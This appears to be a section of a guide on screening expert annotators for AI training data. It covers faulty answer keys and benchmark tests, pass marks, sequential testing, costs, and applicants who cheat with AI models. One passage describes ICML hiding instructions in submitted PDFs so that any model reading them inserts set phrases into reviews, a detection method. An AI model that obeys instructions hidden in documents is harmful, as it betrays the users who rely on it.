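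In several of these projects the answer key is a senior person's judgment, so an applicant with better judgment can lose marks for a correct answer. *Eye of Judgement* (2025) describes a partial remedy. Supervisors in each field wrote the exam and a set of reference scores with comments. When a candidate's score differed from the reference, the supervisor read the candidate's comments to see how serious the difference was. A developer with machine-marked items can do the same with little extra work by asking for a one-sentence explanation of every choice and reading it only when the choice doesn't match the key.

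### Unclear questions and prerequisite questions

Pang and colleagues tested whether workers notice when a question has no single right answer. Workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk read a passage of about 3,000 words and answered ten multiple-choice questions. They also said whether each question was clear and answerable. The researchers had made two of the ten ambiguous on purpose. To pass, a worker had to

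- answer all but one of the clear questions correctly,
- identify at least one of the two ambiguous questions, and
- recognise at least half of the clear questions as clear.

The last rule stops people from passing the second by calling everything ambiguous. Of the 148 workers who finished the test, 45 passed.

The researchers later found that a third question was accidentally ambiguous and left it out of the marking. They had written or reviewed all ten questions themselves, which suggests that a bad item can easily go unnoticed.

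The same device suits experts because real prompts are often vague. A programmer might get a request for "the middle value of a list" and two programs that treat lists of even length differently. Both programs fit the request, so a careful applicant would say that it doesn't specify which treatment is wanted. The developer can also include pairs in which both solutions are flawed and offer "neither" as a response. Guessing then succeeds less often, since a random choice among three responses is right only a third of the time.

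A screening test can also cover the knowledge needed for one piece of work. Mondal, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Talk Doesn't Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!*, studied how well videos explain research papers. For each of 20 papers, they wrote ten questions on the concepts a viewer needs beforehand. They left out the paper's own contributions because the videos were supposed to teach those. Only people who answered at least seven questions correctly could evaluate the videos for that paper.

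A developer could attach a quiz like this to a batch of comparisons. Hanna, the number theorist, might qualify for comparisons about prime numbers but not probability, even though she passed the general test. The drawback is that ten questions for each of 20 topics makes 200 questions, and someone has to verify every answer. This is probably worth the effort only for large batches or for subjects where a general test is a poor measure of what a person knows.

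### Equivalent answers marked wrong

A marking program can reject a correct answer because of its format, even when the answer is a plain number. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, examined the automatic marking of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems widely used to test models. For one question that asks for a price in dollars, the program accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", although the question itself writes prices with two decimal places. It also treated "15.0" as different from "15", and "3 PM" as different from "15:00".

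The researchers found faults in about 30 of the first 100 questions. In 28 of these the fault was in the marking, one had a wrong stored answer, and one was ambiguous. A developer who checks only the stored answers would miss most of these faults, because they show up only when people type in their answers.

Such faults can also spoil judging items. Tan and colleagues found that the marking program had rejected some correct solutions over minor differences in format. If such a solution became the "wrong" half of a pair, the applicant would have to choose between two correct solutions. Tan and colleagues had a second model extract each answer and mark it regardless of format, and dropped the solutions that the model and the program marked differently.

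For solving items, the program should convert the response to a number before comparing it with the key, so that 1/2, 0.5 and 2/4 count as the same answer. The question should also state the unit and how far to round. Exact whole-number answers avoid most of these problems.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

A solution to the cube problem might argue that 1,001 has three prime factors, that cubing involves the number three, and that the answer is therefore 3 × 3 = 9. A program that checks only the final answer will mark it correct. *Let's Verify Step by Step* acknowledges this weakness in its own automatic grading. If the developer pairs this solution with the one that reaches 27, both solutions are bad, and an expert who rejects the one with the invalid argument loses a mark.

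Somebody therefore has to read the solution that the key marks as correct. A language model may not do this reliably. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) inserted errors into 720 mathematical solutions and asked three model judges whether to accept them. When the error changed the final answer, the acceptance rates of two judges, V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, fell by 47 to 98 percentage points. Errors that left the final answer correct hardly changed how often the judges accepted a solution. Stronger models may do better, but a developer should test one on inserted errors before relying on it.

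For some problems, the developer can test the reasoning by changing the numbers. In the cube problem, it could replace 1,001 with 1,729, which is 7 × 13 × 19. Each of these primes allows three remainders, so the correct count is 27, while the nonsense rule still gives 9. This check takes little work because a computer can find the true count for any such number. The developer still has to read the solution, since a badly argued one can use a rule that works.

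### Test suites that reject good code or accept bad code

A test suite can reject correct solutions or accept wrong ones, and expert review doesn't always catch these faults. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that AI companies used to compare models. To select them, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them.

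These 138 problems were not a random sample, so the 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole set. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, which is already 16% of the 500, even though the selection process was meant to remove this kind of fault.

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description. A programmer who fixes the bug but chooses another name fails immediately. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description didn't specify. For example, one problem described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.

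OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a follow-up audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 public problems were broken and withdrew the recommendation. In one example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two.

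The second audit also found tests that let incomplete code pass. Engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all problems, while a review led by AI agents did so in 4.1%. This fault is easy to overlook in screening because applicants who pass with faulty code have no reason to report it, unlike those who fail unfairly.

Both benchmarks took their tests from the histories of real projects, where the tests checked one specific change. Developers who write new problems can avoid some of the problems this causes, but they should still run the test suite on programs whose quality they know. Several correct programs, written by different people from the description alone, should all pass, and several deliberately faulty ones should each fail at least one test.

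The leap-year problem shows why a short test suite is risky. A suite that checks only 2023, 2024 and 2000 will accept the faulty function that tests only for divisibility by 4. Adding 1900 exposes that fault, but the suite still needs 2000 to catch a function that treats no century year as a leap year. This small problem therefore needs at least four tests, while the suites in LMR-BENCH, which cover functions from research papers, have around three.

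### Formal statements with the wrong meaning

A proof checker can't verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose the author wants applicants to prove that the sum of two even integers is even, and defines n as even if n = 2k for some number k. If the definition allows k to be a fraction, every integer counts as even. For example, 3 = 2 × 1.5. An applicant can then prove the statement in one line without knowing anything about even numbers.

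A misstated problem can also be impossible. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 0 − 1 equals 0. The harmless-looking claim that n − 1 is less than n for every natural number n therefore fails when n is 0. A strong applicant might spend half an hour on it before finding out why it can't be proved. A statement can also have conditions that contradict each other, such as x > 1 and x < 0. Any conclusion follows from such conditions, so the checker will accept a proof of any conclusion.

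These mistakes are hard to see in one's own work. A second person who hasn't seen the original can translate the formal statement back into ordinary English, and the author can compare that translation with the original. The author can also test definitions on simple cases, for example by proving in Lean that 4 is even and 3 is not. One concrete example that satisfies all of a theorem's conditions shows that they don't contradict each other. At least one person should complete a proof before the item goes into a test.

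### What wrong keys cost a strong applicant

An error rate of about 5% is realistic. Truong and colleagues cite earlier work that found about 5% of GSM8K's questions invalid. In a blind check of 20 items from *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark about industrial machines, 19 answers matched the stored ones and one differed.

In *BenchBench* (2026), two people audited 146 machine-written test items, and at least one of them saw a fatal flaw in five (3.4%). They gave the same verdict on 97.3% of all the items, but their four disagreements were all among those five. One reviewer per item would probably have missed several of the flawed items.

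Suppose a screening test has 40 pair items and the key is reversed on two of them, or 5%. An applicant earns the mark for each of those two items only if she misjudges the pair. If she judges 95% of pairs correctly, she can expect 38 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.05 = 36.2 marks, instead of the 38 she could expect with a correct key.

| Share of pairs judged correctly | Expected marks, all keys right | Expected marks, two keys reversed |
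|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 38 |
| 95% | 38 | 36.2 |
| 80% | 32 | 30.8 |
| 60% | 24 | 23.6 |
| 50% (guessing) | 20 | 20 |

The strong applicant loses 1.8 marks and the weak one loses 0.4. If e is the share of reversed keys and a is an applicant's true accuracy, her expected score falls by e × (2a − 1), so the loss grows with accuracy and is zero for someone who guesses. With a pass mark of 36, an applicant who is right 95% of the time would now be borderline, and her chance of failing also depends on the test's length.

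Wrong keys do more damage on the hardest items, where the person who wrote the key is most likely to make a mistake. Suppose both wrong keys are among the ten hardest pairs, on which an excellent applicant is right 90% of the time and a good one 60%. With correct keys, they would score 9 and 6 on those ten pairs. With two keys reversed, they would score 7.4 and 5.6, so the gap between them shrinks from 3 marks to 1.8.

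Similarly, DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, rose from third-to-last to second on GSM8K after researchers corrected the benchmark. The other models were good enough at these easy problems that a few bad questions could determine the ranking.

### Finding bad items from applicants' answers

Applicants' answers can show which keys to check again. Strong applicants should do better than weak ones on every item. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) describes the warning signs. Results on a bad item may barely correlate with results on the others, average applicants may beat the best, or stronger applicants may do worse than weaker ones. The last pattern suggests that the key is reversed.

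Suppose that 40 applicants have taken the test. The developer ranks them by their score on all the other items, so that the suspect key doesn't influence the ranking, and counts the correct responses in each group:

| Item | Top 10 | Middle 20 | Bottom 10 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 14 | 5 | Sound item |
| B | 1 | 8 | 6 | Reversed key |
| C | 4 | 15 | 5 | Ambiguity, or a flaw that only the best notice |
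| D | 10 | 20 | 10 | Too easy to separate anyone |

Item C has the response pattern to expect when the solution marked correct has a gap in its reasoning. Most applicants miss the gap and choose that solution, while the best applicants reject it.

The routine then goes as follows:

1. Flag every item on which the top quarter does no better than the bottom quarter, or clearly worse than the middle.
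2. Read what the top applicants answered and the reasons they gave. If seven of the ten typed the same number and it isn't the stored one, the key is probably wrong.
3. Give the item, without its key, to two experts who had no part in writing it.
4. Correct the key, accept the missing form of the answer, or drop the item.
5. Mark everybody again, including the applicants already turned away, and repeat the ranking, since the corrections may change who is in the top group.

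Flagged items need to be inspected because some of them will be sound. If top applicants get a sound item right 80% of the time, there is about a 3% chance that five or fewer of ten top applicants will answer it correctly. In a test of 40 such items, one or two would look suspicious by chance. Truong and colleagues had specialists inspect the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. In the best case, 84% of the flagged questions had real faults and the other eight questions were fine. They also found that no single statistic caught every bad question, so the method doesn't replace checking keys beforehand.

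Hardy and colleagues automate the comparison. For each pair of items, they calculate how well results on one predict results on the other. They assume that success on one item should go with success on the other, so they count the result as negative if success on one goes with failure on the other. They then average each item's results over all its pairs and use the averages to rank items for review. They tested this on a school science pilot with 20 items and 106 respondents, and on much larger sets. It was as good as or better than the standard statistics at ranking bad items first. A developer with 40 applicants can do the calculations in a spreadsheet.

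Many expert projects have far fewer people than that. With three applicants, as in the SQL project, there is no top quarter to consult. The developer can instead run language models on the test, which also finds some bad keys before any applicant takes it. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because models with similar training tend to give similar answers. If most of the models make the same mistake, a correct key will look wrong, so an expert still has to solve the item before anyone changes the key.

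## Setting the length of the test and the pass mark

Even when every answer key is correct, an applicant's score depends partly on luck. A weak applicant may guess well, and a strong one may misread two or three problems. A longer test reduces the effect of luck but takes more of each applicant's time. The pass mark determines whether the test more often admits weak applicants or turns away strong ones.

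### The chance of passing a 30-item test

Suppose a test has n items and a pass mark of c, and an applicant answers each item correctly with probability p, her true accuracy. Her chance of passing is the sum of her chances of getting exactly c right, exactly c + 1 right, and so on up to n:

P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for k = c, c + 1, …, n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n items she gets right. With 30 pair items and a pass mark of 23, an applicant with an accuracy of 0.6, slightly better than guessing, passes about 4% of the time. One with an accuracy of 0.75 passes 51% of the time, and one with 0.9 passes 99% of the time. Other lengths, with the pass mark kept close to 77%, give these chances:

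| Items | Pass mark | Accuracy 0.6 | Accuracy 0.75 | Accuracy 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 17% | 53% | 93% |
| 30 | 23 | 4% | 51% | 99% |
| 60 | 46 | 0.5% | 45% | over 99.9% |

No test of reasonable length can reliably tell whether the middle applicant should pass, because her accuracy is almost exactly at the pass mark. The formula also assumes that the items are equally hard and that success on one is independent of success on another. An applicant may miss five items about the same theorem because of one gap in her knowledge, so those items give less information than five independent ones.

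Exam designers often choose a test's length by its reliability, which measures how precisely the test ranks everybody. Schauber and Homer (2025), in *Challenging the norm*, argue that a pass-or-fail exam should aim for correct decisions instead. They built thousands of artificial exams from real medical exams at the University of Oslo. About 100 items were needed to meet the reliability standard, regardless of how many students failed. When 5% or fewer failed, about 50 items were enough to classify 95% of students correctly. However, if only 5% deserve to fail, passing everybody is also right 95% of the time. A developer who expects to reject most applicants therefore can't assume that 50 items will be enough, and should look at wrong admissions and wrong rejections separately.

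### The mix of applicants

The quality of admitted annotators depends on the applicant pool as well as the test. Suppose 30% of applicants have an accuracy of 0.9 and the rest 0.6. Out of 100 applicants, about 30 strong and 3 weak ones will reach 23 marks, so about 91% of those admitted are strong. If only 10% of applicants were strong, the same test would admit about ten strong and four weak ones, and the strong share would fall to 72%. A recruitment drive that attracts many unqualified people can therefore lower the quality of those admitted.

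The figure of 91% also combines people who barely pass with people who pass easily, and their chances of being strong differ widely. In the first pool, someone who scores exactly 23 has only a 23% chance of being strong. At 24 the chance is 64%, and at 25 it is 91%. The chance rises quickly because a strong applicant is 1.5 times as likely as a weak one to get an item right (0.9 / 0.6) but only a quarter as likely to get it wrong (0.1 / 0.4). One more right answer in place of a wrong one therefore multiplies the odds that an applicant is strong by six.

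Retakes give weak applicants more chances to pass by luck. Bertola (2024), in *Retake Opportunities, Pass Probabilities, and Preparation for Exams*, gives the chance of passing within N attempts as 1 − (1 − q)^N, where q is the chance of passing one attempt. For a weak applicant with a 4.35% chance each time, three attempts raise the chance of passing to 1 − 0.9565³, or about 12%. If everyone who fails retakes the test, up to a limit of three attempts, the share of strong applicants among those admitted falls from 91% to 77%. The developer would also have to give about 231 tests per 100 applicants, about 200 of them to weak applicants.

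Bertola points out that a lucky pass is never corrected by bad luck later, because only those who fail retake the exam. Plentiful retakes also encourage people to take it before they have prepared. A developer can still offer a second test to someone who had a bad day, if it uses new items and combines the scores from both attempts. If the two tests together require 46 right answers out of 60, a weak applicant's total chance of admission stays below 5%.

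### Guessing and item difficulty

Guessing narrows the gap between weak and strong candidates on pair items. Someone who knows the answer to 20% of the pairs and guesses on the rest will be right 60% of the time, and someone who knows 80% will be right 90% of the time. If they had to type their answers and could not guess, they would score 20% and 80%. Nine typed items with a pass mark of five would admit 2% of people like the first and 98% of people like the second, separating them about as well as 30 pairs would. This is a reason to include some typed answers alongside the pairs.

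Item difficulty matters too. Item response theory, a statistical model developed for standardized tests, relates the chance of a right answer to the skill of the person and the properties of the item. In the form used in *Efficient Online Crowdsourcing with Complex Annotations* (2024), with different letters, the formula is

P(right) = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(a(d − s)))

where s is the person's skill, d is the item's difficulty, g is the chance of guessing right, and a is how sharply the item separates people of different skill. For a pair item, g is 0.5. Suppose a is 1, a weak applicant has a skill of 0 and a strong one a skill of 2, and the developer wants to draw the line at 1.

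| Item | Difficulty | Weak applicant | Strong applicant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −2 | 94% | 99% | 5 points |
| Near the line | 1 | 63% | 87% | 23 points |
| Hard | 4 | 51% | 56% | 5 points |

Both applicants get the easy item right and mostly guess on the hard one, so the middle item provides nearly all the information that distinguishes them. Guessing adds more noise to hard items than to easy ones, so the best pair items are slightly easier than the line, and a test with only very hard problems would mostly measure luck.

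Morinaga, Saito and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing*, found that workers on Mechanical Turk who took a difficult qualification test later labelled more accurately, whether the real task was easy or hard. This may not be a reason to prefer hard tests, because the difficult test may simply have been more selective, and items that crowd workers find hard may be about the right difficulty for identifying the good ones. On the harder task, workers who had passed a test also did better than those who held Amazon's Masters Qualification, a status the platform awards.

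Estimating difficulty and the other quantities in the formula takes many test-takers, and a developer may have only a few dozen. *Scoring and Classifying Examinees Using Measurement Decision Theory* (Rudner, 2009) describes a simpler method. The developer gives the items to a small group of people already known to be qualified or unqualified, and records how often the qualified and the unqualified people get each item right. The developer then uses these rates to calculate the chance that a new applicant is qualified.

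In Rudner's example, 20% of examinees are qualified. Qualified examinees have a 60%, 80% and 60% chance of answering items 1, 2 and 3 correctly, compared with 30%, 60% and 50% for unqualified examinees. Getting the first two right and the third wrong is about twice as likely for a qualified examinee as for an unqualified one (0.19 against 0.09). But because so few examinees are qualified, someone with this pattern still has only a 35% chance of being qualified.

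### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

The same calculation allows a test to end early. In sequential testing, the computer updates the chance that an applicant is strong after every answer and stops once that chance is high or low enough. Suppose the developer admits at 95% and rejects at 5%, and that 30% of applicants are strong, as before. A right answer multiplies the odds by 1.5 and a wrong one divides them by 4. One applicant's test might go like this:

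| Answer | Chance that she is strong |
|---|---|
| Before the test | 30% |
| Right | 39% |
| Right | 49% |
| Wrong | 19% |
| Right | 27% |
| Wrong | 8% |
| Wrong | 2%: reject |

She answers six items instead of 30. The test admits someone with no mistakes after ten items and someone with one mistake after 14. On average, a weak applicant answers about eight items and a strong one about 16, so the whole pool averages about ten. The test admits about 2% of weak applicants, compared with 4% for the fixed test, but it rejects about 7% of strong ones, compared with 1%. Lowering the rejection limit from 5% to 1% would protect more of the strong applicants but make the test longer. A wrong answer key also does more harm here than in a fixed test, because two wrong answers at the start are enough to reject an applicant.

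Rudner simulated sequential tests with school mathematics items and four ability levels. With a limit of 15 items, the test classified 75% of the simulated examinees, after 9.1 items on average, and 88% of those classifications were correct. An expert test has an easier task because it sorts people into two groups instead of four, but it will still leave some applicants unclassified when it reaches its limit. *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) warns against setting the limit too low. It simulated the related problem of how many workers to ask about one label, and found that raising the limit from 5 answers to 20 lowered the combined cost of answers and errors.

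A computer can also choose each item based on the answers so far. *Dynamic Question Ordering in Online Surveys* (2016) reports that these adaptive tests can be up to 50% shorter than ordinary ones without losing reliability. They need a large stock of items of known difficulty, so stopping early is probably better for a small specialist test.

### The costs of mistakes and of testing

A pass mark should depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. In *Dichotomous decisions based on dichotomously scored items*, Mellenbergh, Koppelaar and van der Linden calculated pass marks on this basis for a 19-item statistics test taken by 184 psychology students at Utrecht. The teachers wanted to pass students who could answer at least 80% of all the questions that might have been asked. If a wrong pass and a wrong fail were equally bad, the best pass mark was 15. It dropped to 14 if a wrong fail was twice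 as bad and rose to 17 if a wrong pass was three times as bad. With a pass mark of 15, they estimated from their model that 15.6% of all students passed wrongly and 7.0% failed wrongly. With a pass mark of 17, the estimates were 4.0% and 26.7%.

A developer that admits a weak expert mainly loses the money it paid for work it has to throw away. If it takes 20 paid hours at $100 an hour to discover that the expert is weak, the mistake costs about $2,000, and more if the developer has already trained on her labels. Rejecting a strong applicant costs whatever it takes to find another, say $5,000.

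If admitting a weak applicant costs A and rejecting a strong one, who must then be replaced, costs R, then an applicant whose score gives her a chance s of being strong has an expected cost of (1 − s) × A if admitted and s × R if rejected. The developer should therefore admit her if s is greater than A / (A + R). With A at $2,000 and R at $5,000, this threshold is 2,000 / 7,000, or 29%. On the 30-item test, an applicant who scores 23 has a 23% chance of being strong and one who scores 24 has a 64% chance, so the pass mark should be 24. If R were only $1,000, the threshold would be 67% and the pass mark 25. If R were $20,000, the pass mark would be 23.

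The cost of testing determines how long the test should be. Suppose each item takes four minutes and the developer pays applicants $100 an hour. For every 100 applicants, using the best pass mark for each length, the costs are roughly:

| Items | Pass mark | Wrong admissions | Wrong rejections | Cost of mistakes | Cost of testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 11.7 | 2.1 | $34,000 | $6,700 | $40,600 |
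| 20 | 16 | 3.6 | 1.3 | $13,600 | $13,300 | $27,000 |
| 30 | 24 | 1.2 | 0.8 | $6,300 | $20,000 | $26,300 |
| 60 | 47 | 0.1 | 0.1 | $600 | $40,000 | $40,600 |

The prices are invented, but the total cost changes little between 20 and 30 items, so a developer doesn't need to know its costs precisely. The sequential test would cost about $20,000 in total, even though it rejects more strong applicants. Liu and colleagues recommend somewhat more known-answer questions for monitoring annotators, from a few tens to a hundred, partly because annotators can more easily cheat on a small set.

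Choosing the test's length and pass mark requires some idea of how strong and weak applicants perform. One way to get this is to give the test to people whose ability is already known. Powers, Kubota and colleagues (1998), in *Qualifying Essay Readers for an Online Scoring Network (OSN)*, compared experienced and inexperienced essay markers and concluded that a pass mark of about 90% was defensible. Their standard was lenient, because they counted a mark as accurate if it was within one point of the established score. After training, many of the inexperienced markers were as accurate as the experienced ones, so a developer should test both groups after they have read the instructions.

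### Published pass rates

Few projects that hire experts publish how many applicants pass, so most available figures come from crowd workers. Hazra and colleagues tested three groups for their tutoring benchmark. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) used ten questions about short passages, and *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) tried three versions of a test on recognising emotions in recorded speech.

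| Project | People tested | Requirement | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues (QuALITY) | Mechanical Turk workers | All but one clear question right, and ambiguous ones noticed | 45 of 148 (30%) |
| *Single-Turn Debate* | Mechanical Turk workers | 90% threshold on ten questions | 249 of 400 (62%) |
| Hazra and colleagues | Prolific workers with STEM degrees | 8 of 10 | 24 of 33 (73%) |
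| Hazra and colleagues | Undergraduates in the subject | 8 of 10 | 6 of 7 |
| Hazra and colleagues | Doctoral students | 8 of 10 | 3 of 3 |
| *THAI-SER* | Speech annotators | Differed between versions | 40%, 23.5% and 55.9% |

We can learn little from a pass rate about the people who passed. We would expect the 73% pass rate among Prolific workers if every worker had an accuracy of about 82%, but also if about three-quarters had an accuracy of 90% and the rest 60%. The test would have separated more accurate workers from less accurate ones only in the second case, because in the first only luck would have determined who passed.

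A low pass rate doesn't guarantee good work either. Pang and colleagues' test turned away 70% of applicants, but they later excluded 11 workers for low accuracy, most of them after the first or second round. In the Thai project, annotators agreed with each other slightly more after the version of the test that passed the most people, but recognised the intended emotions slightly less often. The researchers concluded that stricter tests improve the data only marginally and that overly complex ones reduce the supply of annotators. Judgements of emotion in speech are harder to mark right or wrong than answers in mathematics, so a strict test may improve the data more when the annotators are mathematicians.

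### Fields with few experts

A developer that wants experts who are right 90% of the time will reject many of them if it sets the pass mark at 90%. An applicant whose true accuracy is 90% has only a 65% chance of getting the required 27 of 30 items right. If six such people in the world work on a topic and all of them apply, the developer can expect to reject two. With a pass mark of 23, it would probably reject none.

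A developer can replace the experts it loses to screening if the field is large. In a small field, it may have to send the comparisons they would have judged to someone from a neighbouring speciality, who could be less accurate than anyone it rejected, and it has fewer people to give independent opinions on the same pair. A very strict pass mark also makes it harder to find out later whether scores predict good labels, because everyone admitted has nearly the same score.

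Mellenbergh and colleagues note that when nearly all applicants are weak, the pass mark that minimises total mistakes becomes very high, and some of the few good applicants fail because of who else applied. They call this a serious drawback for the individual, though correct for the institution. It is also a drawback for a developer short of experts, unless the developer gives wrong rejections a realistically high weight when setting the pass mark.

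A provisional band lets the developer test borderline applicants again before making a final decision. The developer could admit everyone who scores 25 or more, reject everyone below 23, and give those who score 23 or 24 a second test of 30 new items with a pass mark of 24. With the earlier mix of applicants, about five out of 100 would fall in the band, two of them strong. The developer would admit nearly all of the 30 strong applicants and, on average, fewer than one weak applicant, compared with about three weak applicants under a single test with a pass mark of 23. In a very small field, the band can start lower.

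The second stage can also be paid work. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) objects that people who fail a screening test have often worked for nothing. One alternative it describes is to pay many people for a first task and let only those who do well continue. Pang and colleagues paid $5 for taking their test and $5 more for passing. A developer could give provisional experts real comparisons that an established expert also labels, and use their labels only after they have qualified. Admitting the wrong person to the band then costs little more than the pay for those hours, so it is reasonable to give more people a chance.

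## Preventing cheating on the screening test

These calculations hold only if applicants answer the items themselves, and checkable items make it easy to cheat. A response usually has to be short and in a fixed format for a computer to mark it, so a copied answer looks the same as one the applicant worked out. The answer to the cube problem is 9 whether Hanna solved it or a friend told her. Code and formal proofs are longer, but applicants can test copied work before submitting it. For example, they can check a proof in Lean on their own computers and get the same result the developer will.

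### What AI models can already answer

Cheating used to require help from someone who knew the answer, but AI models can now solve most problems suitable for a screening test, because those problems have to be easy enough for an honest expert to solve in minutes. The best AI system in First Proof's second round solved most of the research problems, which are far harder than anything a screening test could include. Candidates can also use AI to cheat on judging items, since even cheap open-weight models grade proofs about as well as leading models.

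In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume describes how a programming test at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was no longer an effective way to screen candidates once those models could do it well. From early 2024, more than 1,000 candidates for engineering jobs took the test at home, with up to four hours to make a program run faster on a simulated chip. By May 2025, over half of them would have scored higher by leaving the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of them. Hume rewrote the test to start where that model had begun to struggle and cut the time to two hours. The new version worked for several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour. After two hours, it had matched the best human score, which came from someone who had relied heavily on an earlier Claude model.

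People could still beat Claude Opus 4.5 when they had unlimited time, but a screening test has to have a time limit. Newer models are stronger, so developers should assume that a current model can pass their test until they have tried one on it and seen the model fail.

### How many people cheat

Contractors who help train OpenAI's models have lost work for using AI. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media article, draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one described "tons" of cases in a group of thousands. One contractor who had used AI shared what they said was a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models and that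 it removes experts immediately once it confirms they have used one.

These people were all already doing paid work, so the report is evidence of cheating on the job, not on the entry test. But someone who pastes a model's answers into paid work has at least as much reason to do so on a test that decides whether they get the work. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one, which no entry test can prevent.

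"Tons" in a group of thousands could mean 1% or 20%. The measured rates come from other settings and vary widely. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) used keystroke records and a text classifier to estimate that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers summarising research abstracts had used a language model. It warned that this figure might not apply to tasks that suit models less well. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 finding that 34% of Prolific participants admitted using models for open-ended questions. It also surveyed 155 researchers about the problem, nine of whom said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey, which the survey had not prohibited.

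The best evidence on experts comes from ICML, a large machine-learning conference. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues checked reviewers who had agreed not to use language models at the 2026 conference. They hid an instruction in each submitted PDF for any model reading it to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was below one in ten billion. The check caught 506 reviewers, who had written 795 reviews with AI, about 1% of all reviews.

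The true rate among reviewers under the ban must be higher, because the 1% is a share of all reviews, including those by people the conference allowed to use AI, and the trick mostly catches reviewers who give the PDF to a model and copy out its text. The method was also public for almost the whole review period. The reviewers it caught were qualified, had accepted the rule and had their own papers at stake, and the conference rejected 497 papers as a result. Expertise evidently doesn't prevent cheating, but none of these figures gives the rate on a paid screening test.

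### The share of cheats among those admitted

Even a small number of cheats can make up a large share of the people who pass. Suppose that ten of 100 applicants cheat and almost all of them pass. The other 90 resemble the pool used earlier to set the pass mark, in which 30% judge pairs with an accuracy of 0.9 and the rest with 0.6. With 30 items and a pass mark of 23, about 27 strong and 3 weak honest applicants pass. The share of cheats among those admitted is therefore

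10 / (10 + 27 + 3) = 25%

Bayes' rule gives the share of cheaters among those admitted. If a share c of applicants cheat, cheaters pass with probability k, and honest applicants pass with probability h, that share is ck / (ck + (1 − c)h). Here c is 0.1, k is nearly 1 and h is about 0.33, so about 25% of those admitted are cheaters. The share would be 6% if only 2% of applicants cheated, and 60% if a third did, as in the crowd-work studies.

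A stricter pass mark makes the problem worse, because it turns away honest people and hardly any cheats:

| Pass mark | Honest applicants admitted | Cheats admitted | Share of cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 29.5 | 10 | 25% |
| 24 | 27.4 | 10 | 27% |
| 27 | 17.5 | 10 | 36% |

Some applicants who cheat may be good judges who did it to save effort. If 30% of cheats are strong, as in the rest of the pool, then 75% of those admitted are strong, compared with 91% if nobody cheats. That is still a large drop for a developer that has paid for 30 items per applicant.

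Very high scores can also suggest cheating. A strong honest applicant answers all 30 questions correctly about 4% of the time, while someone copying from a model that is 98% accurate does so 55% of the time. In this pool, about five of every six applicants with a perfect score would be cheating. In a real pool, an honest applicant with a perfect score might be the best expert who applied, so a perfect score is a reason to talk to an applicant rather than reject them.

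### What each kind of cheating leaves behind

People who ask an AI model for the answer often finish unusually quickly. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed AI use in their data, 28 named quick completion as a sign, and 28 also named an AI-like writing style. Writing style can't reveal AI use when the response is a number. An answer that appears all at once instead of key by key suggests pasting, but an applicant can avoid both the speed and pasting signs by reading the answer off a phone, waiting a few minutes and typing it.

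Mistakes copied from a model may be harder to disguise. A developer that has run several models on the test to find bad answer keys also knows which wrong answers those models give. Suppose an applicant gives the same wrong answers as a model on three typed items. If an honest person who missed an item would give the model's answer one time in five, all three would match by chance once in 125 times. Pair items don't allow this comparison because each has only one wrong choice.

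Applicants who have seen leaked or shared answers do better on old items than on new ones, for example getting 14 of 15 old items right but only 8 of 15 new ones. If the old and new items are equally hard, an honest applicant with 22 right answers would do at least that much better on the old items about 2% of the time, so the developer would see a few such gaps among hundreds of honest applicants. Scores that rise from month to month are another sign of a leak. Leaks can come from applicants or from the company. The job site aitrainer.work relays warnings that a data breach at Mercor may have exposed interview-scoring rules, though it doesn't establish that any applicant used them.

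Hiring someone else to take the test is the form of cheating most likely to be discovered after admission, when an annotator who scored 28 starts making elementary mistakes. She may also be unable to explain her own answers. But if she uses a model for the paid work, the quality of her work may never drop.

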